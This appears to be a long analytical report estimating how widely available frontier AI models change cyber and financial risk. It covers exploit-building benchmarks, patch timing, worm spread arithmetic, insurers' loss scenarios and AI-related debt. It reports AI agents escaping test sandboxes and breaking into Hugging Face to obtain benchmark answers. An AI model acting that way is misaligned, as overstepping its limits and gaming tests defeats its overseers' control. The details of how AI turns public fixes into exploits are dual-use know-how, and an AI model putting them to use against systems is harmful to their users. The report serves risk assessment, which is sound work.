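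GLM-5.3 does much worse at whole operations. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Completing an attack at least once is a generous standard, since even an unreliable model can do it with enough attempts. Z.ai acknowledges the same weakness, KrASIA reports. A risk model should therefore raise the chance of success much more at the early steps than at the later ones.

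### The patch gap

Developers usually fix a flaw by publishing a new version of the program, and anyone can compare it with the old version to work out what was wrong. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. During this time, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw and exploit it on machines that haven't been updated.

Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies may delay an update because they often test it first in case it crashes their systems, and because installing it can mean shutting down machines that people need.

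Delay used to be fairly safe because attackers were slow too. In 2020 the security company Mandiant studied 25 flaws and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI shortens this time. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users have not fixed.)

Researchers tested whether models could build exploits from 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. Each model received the change to the source code, its severity rating and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file through the old copy and failed on the new one, which ruled out exploits of unrelated flaws. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of the 18 in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. The fix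 behind that first exploit was public for 18 days before Mozilla released the corrected version of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each.

Microsoft does not publish Windows source code, so for 21 Windows fixes the models had to compare compiled programs. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws and gained full control through eight, at a cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 for each of the eight. No other model gained full control. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. Companies that use such ratings to decide what to fix first may therefore be leaving dangerous flaws until last.

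Both tests were easier than a real attack. The Firefox component ran on its own, without the browser's other protections, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also told the models which change was the security fix.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI ran with GLM-5.3. The model had to attack the whole browser, using only what was public on the day each Firefox version came out. It also had to work out which recent changes were security fixes, which Mozilla disguises as ordinary improvements (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). The goal was a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. GLM-5.3 achieved this against all six versions released between 17 September and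 26 October. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, which is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. A newcomer would pay closer to the higher figure unless somebody shared a working set-up. Later attackers would then need only the $1,000.

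Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that Mozilla did not know about. GLM-5.3 found it again in every attempt, according to KIberblick. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder.

Epoch AI spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome, without success. The failure is compatible with GLM-5.3's results on ExploitBench, where an exploit has to defeat only one component. Ament and colleagues regard it as weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. But it is a good reason not to apply the Firefox price to all software.

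### A worked race

Whether a fix arrives in time depends on two durations:

```
days of exposure before the fix ships = days until the fix ships − days to build the exploit
(zero if the result is negative)
```

The Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were public for a median of 19 days before release. Mozilla has since moved to roughly weekly updates. The six versions in Epoch AI's test covered 40 days, so each was current for 6.7 days on average. In the 19-day case, the table assumes that an attacker starts work when a fix becomes public. In the 6.7-day case, it assumes that the attacker starts on the day a new version comes out and that the next version contains the fix.

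| Time to build the exploit | Exposure if the fix ships after 19 days | Exposure if it ships after 6.7 days |
|---|---|---|
| one month | none | none |
| 48 hours | 17 days | 4.7 days |
| 12 hours | 18.5 days | 6.2 days |
| 1 hour | 19 days | 6.6 days |

When exploits took a month to develop, fixes shipped before attackers were ready, even on the slower update schedule. An AI that needs 48 hours leaves users on that schedule exposed for 17 days. Making the AI 48 times faster adds only two more days, because it already finishes the exploit well before the fix ships. Weekly updates remove about 12 days of exposure whichever AI the attacker uses. From here on, faster models should worry an assessor less than models that succeed against more flaws or cost less.

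The calculation stops when the fix ships, but users remain exposed until they install it. Firefox has about 200 million users. If half of those still on the old version updated every two days (an invented rate), about 18 million would remain exposed a week after release. Companies are often slower. Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90 percent of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues.

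Some machines go without updates for months. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, so even an attacker who took weeks to build an exploit could have hit the same machines. Faster exploit building most affects organisations that update within two or three weeks, since that used to be quick enough. The slowest organisations were already exposed, but more people can now attack them through more flaws.

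Real attackers already exploit some flaws within a day of disclosure. According to Digital Today, Google's *M-Trends 2026* records attacks through a flaw in the software tool Langflow 20 hours after disclosure, and through one in another tool, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. These are notable cases rather than averages, and speed alone does not prove that the attackers used AI.

Mozilla thinks that making flaws easier to find will eventually favour defenders. An attacker could always spend months looking for one flaw, while the defender had to find them all. If a machine can find every flaw that a person can, the defender can remove them first. Schneier (2026) agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, provided that defenders can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. The patch gap makes this condition hard to meet, since each of the 271 fixes also gave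 attackers a clue. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla plans to reduce the danger by publishing fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times, so that an attacker who needs two flaws has fewer clues to the second.

### Flaws, attacks and losses since 2025

Counts of flaws are the easiest figures to find but the least informative about harm. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Each flaw they fixed reduced the danger. An assessor should count flaws found, attacks attempted and losses suffered separately.

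The first well-documented large operation run mostly by AI was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. If staff time was the limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so people still had to check its results. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify the account.

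The campaign is evidence of more attempts per actor. It is weaker evidence about new actors, because a state-backed group could already conduct espionage. The known losses were information stolen from a few victims.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark, left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers, Clubic reports. The intrusion had no human attacker. Anthropic and independent researchers also disclosed cases that summer of AI agents leaving test environments and breaking into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Because the targets were real, these incidents are stronger evidence about capability than a simulation. They are weak evidence about criminals, and a risk model that counts only people with harmful intent would put the probability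 of such an event at zero.

In an earlier sign of criminal interest in open models, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 as a hacking tool in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show that some attackers had access to the model and wanted to use it, but not how many attacks followed.

In October 2026, so many developers disclosed critical flaws in popular software that people called the month Black October. The best-known case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. Researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's developers published emergency fixes on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation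 and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). The event combined very widely shared software, early leaks and attackers with capable AI, yet the known damage came mostly from the emergency response. The estimate should include that damage, because an assessor who counts only stolen data would record almost no loss from an event that took major websites partly offline.

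At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. This would be the largest loss among these incidents, but it is poor evidence about AI's effect on cyber attacks. Thieves stole huge sums from cryptocurrency companies long before capable models existed, so an assessor would need to know how this attack worked before attributing any of the loss to the spread of AI capabilities.

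### The dispute over an open Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos if attackers got hold of it. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities could be severe.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued a few weeks before the end of October that these warnings had been wrong. GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more incidents as existing trends accelerated,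 but not a sudden jump in risk.

The October disclosures made Lambert less confident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that he still largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and that he is no cyber expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software. He would consider it worse if public infrastructure went down. He also points out that the Firefox exploit is only one step, because an attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

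Some critics replied that Lambert was refuting a prediction of true disaster that nobody serious in AI safety had made. Lambert answers with the quotations from April, and Wiblin's supports him. The other two are harder to judge because Anthropic and Mowshowitz don't say how much damage would count as severe fallout or chaos. The critics' better point, which Lambert now accepts, is that many people had described a new period of instability rather than a collapse.

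The main weakness in Lambert's argument is that it compares two different dates. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, selected defenders had used Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found thousands of flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the same capability before defenders had done any of that work. A quiet September is therefore evidence about an open release after defenders have had a head start, but much weaker evidence about a release without one.

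A month is also too short to learn much about rare events. If the open release had raised the rate of catastrophic attacks to one a year, there would still be a 92 percent chance of seeing none in the first month. At a rate of one a week, that chance would be about 1 percent, so the quiet month is evidence against predictions of weekly catastrophes. Even WannaCry, which used a ready-made exploit that someone else had leaked, struck two months after the fix was released.

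Still, Lambert is right that a very capable open model did not quickly bring down the internet, and an assessor whose risk model predicted otherwise should revise it. The error is most likely in the later steps, where the probabilities that an attacker with an exploit will reach victims, avoid detection and cause lasting damage may be too high. The assessor should lower those probabilities but keep the high ones for finding flaws and building exploits, because the evidence for them is strong.

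### What would make an attack catastrophic

More frequent attacks of ordinary size would be expensive, but a catastrophe requires many organisations to fail together or one essential service to fail for a long time. Shared software makes the former possible. If a flaw exists in every copy of a program, the attacker can reuse the same exploit, so the number of potential victims is roughly:

```
organisations within reach = users of the software × share still unpatched × share exposed to the internet
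```

The first factor was very high for PHP2Shell, but the emergency fixes and the sites that restricted access reduced the other two. A popular product can be easier to defend than an obscure one, because one developer's fix can protect everyone and people hear about it quickly. The danger is greatest when many people use a program without knowing it, for instance because it is a small component of another product.

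Attackers who have to choose and attack each victim can reach only a limited number before defenders react. Self-spreading code removes this limit. Suppose each infected machine tries to infect five others before its owner disconnects it. The outbreak will tend to grow if more than 20 percent of machines are vulnerable, because each infected machine then infects more than one other on average. At 30 percent, each infects 1.5 others on average, and the twentieth round alone brings about 3,300 new infections from a single starting point. At 10 percent, each infects only 0.5 others, and an outbreak reaches two machines on average before it ends.

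The patch gap therefore matters most for self-spreading code. Nearly every machine may still be vulnerable to a worm that appears 48 hours after a fix becomes public, but after two months only those whose owners neglected to update are. Patched machines can still be infected, however, because a worm can also spread with stolen passwords, as NotPetya did.

Turning an exploit into a worm also requires an attacker who wants a worm. Criminals who live off ransoms have to negotiate with victims and avoid attention, and a worm that disables thousands of hospitals at once makes both harder. States can lose control of a worm and damage themselves or their allies. These reasons for restraint do not apply to everyone, and the attackers behind NotPetya released it anyway.

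Equipment that is slow to patch can prolong a disruption. Factories, power plants and hospitals run control systems and medical devices that can stop for updates only at fixed times, if the manufacturer supplies updates at all. Xiao and colleagues expect this equipment to become even more exposed as exploits get cheaper. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI's researchers worry particularly about routers and phones, whose updates can take weeks or months to arrive.

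Some direct evidence comes from Dragos, an industrial security company, which tested OpenAI's least restricted models on a simulated power plant. Clubic reports that the models, given very little information at the start, found two previously unknown flaws in the engineering software that would have let an attacker read the rules for when circuit breakers open. Reading these rules is only preparation for an attack. The attacker would still need to change them without the operators noticing and understand how the grid would respond. Dragos concludes that such preparation requires less and less skill, which would bring more actors to the point where specialised engineering knowledge is the bottleneck.

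### Insurers' loss scenarios

Insurers have to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened, because a single event could produce claims from thousands of customers. Since 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and several partners have published detailed scenarios of such attacks, none of which depends on AI.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| US power grid (Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, 2015) | malicious code damages 50 generators; 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power | $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the worst version |
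| Cloud provider (Lloyd's and Cyence, 2017) | an attack interrupts the services of businesses that rent computing | $4.6–53 billion |
| Leaked flaw (Lloyd's and Cyence, 2017) | criminals buy a report on a flaw in an operating system with 45 percent of the market | $9.7–28.7 billion |
| Contagious ransomware (the CyRiM project, 2019) | an email attack encrypts 30 million devices at more than 600,000 businesses within a day | $85–193 billion |
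| Payment system (Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, 2023) | an attack disrupts a major payment system, with effects over five years | $2.2–16 trillion, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion |

The estimates are not directly comparable. Those for the power grid and payment scenarios include effects on the whole economy, while the two from 2017 mostly cover losses to affected businesses. Much of the variation also comes from how long the disruption lasts. In the 2017 study, for instance, the estimated loss for the cloud provider scenario ranges from $4.6 billion to $53 billion depending on the severity of the interruption.

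The leaked-flaw scenario is the closest to AI diffusion. An analyst leaves a bag on a train with a printed report about the flaw inside. The report reaches an underground market, where an unknown number of criminals buy it and build their own exploits. In 2017 this took bad luck and several groups of skilled criminals. Now a public fix can reveal the flaw, and a downloadable model can do much of the work of building an exploit. The scenario also assumes a single flaw, whereas several critical ones appeared close together in October 2026, when the people who would respond were already busy.

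A contagious ransomware attack would cost 9 to 19 times as much as NotPetya did. CyRiM, a research project by insurers and universities, estimated that insurance would cover only $10–27 billion of the loss, or about an eighth.

An assessor can take the loss per success from a scenario and estimate separately how often it would happen. As an invented example, suppose that contagious ransomware on this scale has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is then $0.9–1.9 billion a year. If wide availability of AI tripled that chance, as it roughly tripled experts' estimate for a $10 billion worm in the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey, the expected loss would rise to $2.6–5.8 billion a year. The larger event may need a different multiplier, since better AI could help a worm start without helping it reach 30 million devices.

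The same multiplier would be hard to justify for the power grid, because the attackers in that scenario must also damage physical machinery. Lloyd's judged the scenario improbable but likely enough to fall within the 1-in-200-year standard that insurers use to test whether they could survive a bad year. If the annual probability were exactly 1 in 200, a loss of $243 billion would average about $1.2 billion a year. Even a blackout affecting 93 million people would fall well short of Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe.

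## Estimating the effect on economic and financial stability

The spread of AI can cause heavy economic losses even if everyone uses it lawfully. An assessor should estimate the losses from three mechanisms separately, because the mechanisms have different causes and harm different people.

| What goes wrong | How diffusion contributes | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in AI fail | cheap rival models reduce the profits meant to pay for data centres | shareholders, then lenders |
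| Firms act alike | many firms adopt the same model and make the same mistake or sell at the same time | banks, funds and their customers |
| Automation outpaces adjustment | affordable AI replaces workers faster than they find new jobs | workers, then governments that tax wages |

Failed AI investments and fast automation could happen together. If capable models become nearly free, AI could replace many workers while earning its developers very little.

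### Cheap rivals and revenue

In October 2026 DeepSeek charged businesses as little as 15 cents per million tokens of input, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). In one week that month, Chinese models received 48 percent of requests on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 percent.

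Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, and that Anthropic abandoned a planned price rise. Customers would have to use Luna five times as much for OpenAI's revenue from it to stay the same.

Customers can also move only part of their work to a cheaper model. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) gives an example from the coding company Cursor, which compared two ways of building a web browser from scratch. Using GPT-5.5 for the whole job cost just over $10,000, while splitting it between Cursor's own model and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. Anthropic still earned something from the split job, but much less than OpenAI would have earned from the whole job.

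Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, an opinion piece, argues that cheap open-weight models can do almost everything customers want, so OpenAI and Anthropic will never reach the more than $1 trillion in annual revenue they need to be profitable. Revenue so far is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion in September, while six leading Chinese developers had $11 billion. The Chinese companies therefore had about 9 percent of the combined revenue, despite their large share of requests on OpenRouter, which probably attracts developers who care more than most about price.

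Chinese developers also struggle to capture the revenue their rivals lose, because anyone can host an open-weight model and charge less than its developer. On one day in September, other hosts processed 75 percent of the tokens for Z.ai's GLM-5 on OpenRouter, and some sold DeepSeek V4 Pro for 87 percent less than DeepSeek did. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* reports that Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax have lost a combined $150 billion in market value from their peaks. Diffusion may therefore reduce profits for all developers instead of shifting profits from one country to another.

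### From profits to share prices

A share price depends on profits many years ahead. If profits grow at a steady rate forever, a company's value is:

```
value = next year's profit ÷ (return investors require − growth rate of profit)
```

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion next year, expect its profits to grow 6 percent a year and require a 10 percent return. The company is worth $250 billion. If cheap rivals reduce expected growth to 4 percent, its value falls by a third to $167 billion, even though next year's expected profit is unchanged. If growth stays at 6 percent but higher interest rates raise the required return to 11 percent, its value falls by a fifth to $200 billion. Because either change lowers the share price, a fall in the price alone does not show whether diffusion caused it.

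The clearest case so far came in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The fall erased almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips if they could build good models with less computation. Instead, the large technology companies raised their spending over the following months, and Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June. The episode is strong evidence that news of a cheap rival can move share prices, but weak evidence about the effect on lenders, because the losses fell on shareholders and reversed within months.

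The falls of late 2026 lasted longer and had more causes. They began soon after the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) attributed a one-day fall of 2.58 percent later that month to the cost of AI infrastructure. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026) attributed the index's fall of more than 3.5 percent on 30 October to the same cost and to doubts about whether the spending would pay off.

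On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest of these companies, briefly traded 20 percent below its October record. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce* gave four reasons for the fall: the industry's growing debt, election results that made stricter regulation more likely, new tariffs and rising inflation. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG blamed higher interest rates, which had made investors doubt that the industry could keep financing its expansion.

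Another fall, of 2.37 percent, followed on 4 December. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 percent below its target. Nvidia's problems included a late quarterly report and a Senate inquiry into the suspected diversion of its chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relayed the explanation that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2, had started slowly, and mentioned growing Chinese competition.

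Cheap rivals were therefore at most one cause among several, and an assessor should not count the whole fall as an effect of diffusion. A better test would compare AI shares with the rest of the market in the days after each strong open-weight release. If AI shares regularly did worse by a few percent, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect. Even then, lower revenue at one developer may not reduce the industry's total demand. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* argues that slower growth at OpenAI need not mean fewer chip orders overall.

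### From share prices to lenders

Borrowing spreads losses beyond shareholders. Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion in loans. If demand is lower than expected and the data centre ends up worth only $7 billion, the developer loses its $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. Without the loans, the developer's shareholders would bear the whole $3 billion loss.

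Much of this borrowing does not appear on the large technology companies' balance sheets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, describes how a cloud company signs a long contract to rent a data centre that another company will own, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the cloud company does not record the lease as a liability until it can use the building. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl has an 80 percent stake, which keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

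Diffusion threatens such loans if lower prices for AI leave developers with less money to rent computing, or if more efficient models reduce the amount they need. The loans also often run for more than ten years, while the chips may be out of date much sooner. But cheap models need computers too, and a data centre can run DeepSeek's models as easily as OpenAI's, so its lenders will be repaid if enough customers rent the computers.

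Some lenders are already worried. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* reports that the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, rose to almost 18 percent in November, when the US government paid about 5 percent. Analysts use a rough rule to turn such a gap into a chance of default:

```
yearly chance of default ≈ extra yield ÷ share of their money that lenders lose in a default
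```

If lenders would lose 60 percent, the extra 13 percentage points of yield imply about a 22 percent chance of that loss each year. The true chance is probably lower, because investors also demand extra yield for holding a bond that is hard to value or sell.

CoreWeave is riskier than most borrowers, but the sector's total debt is large. Debt issuance for advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October 2026, according to Federal Reserve findings reported in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). Such borrowing made up nearly a third of new investment-grade debt from companies outside finance, up from less than 6 percent three years earlier. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion in exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, the vehicles that finance them and the utilities involved, according to *Federal Reserve Finds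 Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Exposure is much larger than the likely loss. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of that $1 trillion and banks lost 60 percent of the defaulted amount, the loss would be $60 billion. The six largest American banks earned more than $140 billion in 2024, so they could probably cover that from profits. The Federal Reserve also notes that the biggest technology companies guarantee many of these projects and might absorb the losses themselves, though their losses would then be much larger than their balance sheets suggest.

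### The Bank of England's scenario

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) estimates how much a collapse in AI valuations would reduce British output. In the scenario, investors lose confidence in AI's productivity and profits, starting in the United States. American share prices fall 45 percent over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar stays weaker.

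British output falls by 2.2 percentage points, or about £66 billion of a yearly output of roughly £3 trillion. More expensive credit accounts for 1.1 points of the fall and lower share prices for 0.8 points. In the recession of 2008–09, British output fell by about 6 percent.

The assumed fall in share prices is severe. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If all other shares held their value, AI shares would have to fall 90 percent for the index to fall 45 percent. A fall of 60 percent in AI shares and 30 percent in the others would have the same effect, so the scenario is best understood as a general loss of confidence. The falls in late 2026 were much more concentrated. Xinhua reports, for example, that health care and most other shares outside technology held up better on 4 December.

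The Bank concludes that British banks could withstand the scenario, because they had passed stress tests that covered economic damage on this scale. But the markets for American and British government bonds kept working in its analysis, and the Bank warns that the damage could have been worse if they had not. The AI analysis also leaves out effects through the labour market.

The scenario gives the size of the damage but not its probability, and cheap rival models are only one possible trigger. To estimate how much of the expected loss is due to diffusion, an assessor has to judge how much diffusion raises the chance of such a collapse. If diffusion raised the yearly chance from 10 to 12 percent (invented figures), the expected loss would rise by 2 percent of £66 billion, or about £1.3 billion a year.

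This estimate will need frequent revision because the debt is growing fast. The five largest AI cloud companies owed only 3 percent of outstanding investment-grade dollar debt at the end of 2025, but issued more than 15 percent of the new debt in the first months of 2026. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) says that the small amount of existing debt had helped contain the immediate risk. The same fall in share prices could do more damage in 2028, when lenders will have much more at stake.

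### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB) reached a more worrying conclusion about debt in its November 2026 Financial Stability Review. It estimated that eight companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments by mid-year. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* puts the figure at $4.5 trillion, 287 percent more than in 2025, which implies a 2025 total of about $1.2 trillion. Most of these commitments are payments for buildings, chips and services over many years. They become losses only if a company cannot pay or no longer needs what it agreed to buy.

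The ECB compares the shift to debt-funded AI investment with both the dotcom and the subprime bubbles, which had very different consequences. The Nasdaq fell 78 percent between 2000 and 2002, but shareholders bore most of the losses and the American recession of 2001 was mild. In 2008, the losses hit heavily indebted banks and funds. AI investment looked more like the dotcom boom while companies paid for it from profits and share sales, but the subprime comparison becomes more relevant as they borrow instead.

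The ECB is also concerned about circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although the money came from its own investment. If the developer loses its customers to a cheaper rival, the chipmaker loses a buyer and much of its investment. Lenders who relied on the reported sales would have overestimated demand.

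The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB says competition from cheaper AI models could undermine the expected profits. The ECB also warns that a credit-driven boom could end in overcapacity and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the world economy (潇湘, *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀*, 2026). Railways and fibre-optic cables are precedents, since both remained useful after many of the original investors lost their money.

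The ECB considers euro-area banks well placed to absorb shocks. Problem loans were at a record low of 2.2 percent in September, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Investment funds and hedge funds are weaker. When investors withdraw their money, a fund may have to sell good assets along with bad ones, which lowers prices for other owners. TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* reports that the ECB cited the recent collapse of an American hedge fund as a warning about AI investments made with borrowed money. Banks also depend on such funds for part of their funding, so healthy loan books do not fully protect them.

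### When many firms follow the same model

Financial firms can also lose money together because they use similar AI. One way is herding, in which traders copy one another or respond to the same signal in the same way. Another is correlated error, in which firms make the same mistake even if none of them knows what the others are doing.

Suppose ten funds own the same shares, and each fund that sells lowers the price by a further 0.5 percentage points. Each fund uses a risk model that triggers a sale once the price has fallen by a set percentage. If the ten triggers are 5 percent, 6 percent and so on up to 14 percent, a 5 percent fall makes one fund sell and the total fall is 5.5 percent. If all ten funds use a model with a 5 percent trigger, they all sell and the total fall is 10 percent. If the shared trigger is 9 percent, no fund sells after this shock. A market in which funds use identical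 models can therefore look calm until a larger shock makes them all sell at once.

For errors in lending, the effect depends on how closely the errors at different banks are related:

```
variability of the average loss = variability at one bank × √(c + (1 − c) ÷ n)
```

Here n is the number of banks and c is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Suppose each of 25 banks has losses that typically vary by $100 million from year to year. If their errors are unrelated, the average loss per bank varies by $20 million, because good years at some banks offset bad years at others. If the correlation is 0.5, it varies by $72 million. With thousands of banks it would still vary by about $71 million, so having many banks gives little protection if they share a model that makes their errors correlated.

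Using models from different companies may not prevent correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The models were answering test questions, not making loan decisions, but the results are a good reason to measure the correlation between models' errors instead of counting suppliers.

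Experiments on herding are more reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic laboratory study in which each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what others have done. Language models relied more on their private hints and followed the crowd less than human participants had. But they could be led to herd when the instructions told them to maximise profit and following others was the best strategy. The experiment gave the traders different hints, whereas in a real market many copies of a model may read the same news and reach the same conclusion without copying anyone.

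Markets provide evidence about the risks of similar trading strategies, though not about language models in particular. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used similar mathematical strategies lost heavily within days, probably because one or more of them had to sell quickly. The Bank of England reports that sales by indebted hedge funds amplified movements in British government bonds after the Middle East conflict began in 2026. Similar strategies are therefore already dangerous, but it is unclear how much more alike AI will make them. The Federal Reserve has warned that trading systems with similar AI models could move together and increase volatility in a crisis, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026).

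Diffusion can reduce this danger by giving firms more models to choose from. In OpenRouter's October figures, two randomly chosen requests had about a 15 percent chance of going to models from the same developer. With two equally popular developers, the chance would be 50 percent. But banks may choose from a much shorter list than OpenRouter's customers, and distillation can make models from different companies behave similarly. Firms that use the same supplier are also exposed to the same outages and cyber attacks on it. An assessor should therefore ask banks which models they use for each important decision, then test those models on the same cases and record how often they make the same mistake.

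### When automation moves too fast

AI could also cause an economic shock by doing its job well. Workers have always moved out of declining occupations, but this takes time, so the effect of automation depends on how quickly it happens as well as how many jobs it replaces. A simple formula from labour economics shows why:

```
unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)
```

Here s is the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find one. The figures that follow are invented. If f is 25 percent and s is about 1.04 percent, unemployment settles at 4 percent. The table shows what would happen if AI also replaced 12 percent of jobs at an even pace over two or ten years.

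| Time over which AI replaces the jobs | Unemployed people who find work each month | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| no automation | 25% | 4.0% |
| ten years | 25% | 4.4% |
| two years | 25% | 5.8% |
| two years | 15% | 9.3% |

The last row assumes that employers also hire fewer people, perhaps because AI can do the jobs that displaced workers would normally take. Together, the two changes bring unemployment to 9.3 percent, which is much worse than either change alone and close to the American peak of 10 percent in 2009. In the US labour force of about 172 million, that would mean 16 million people unemployed.

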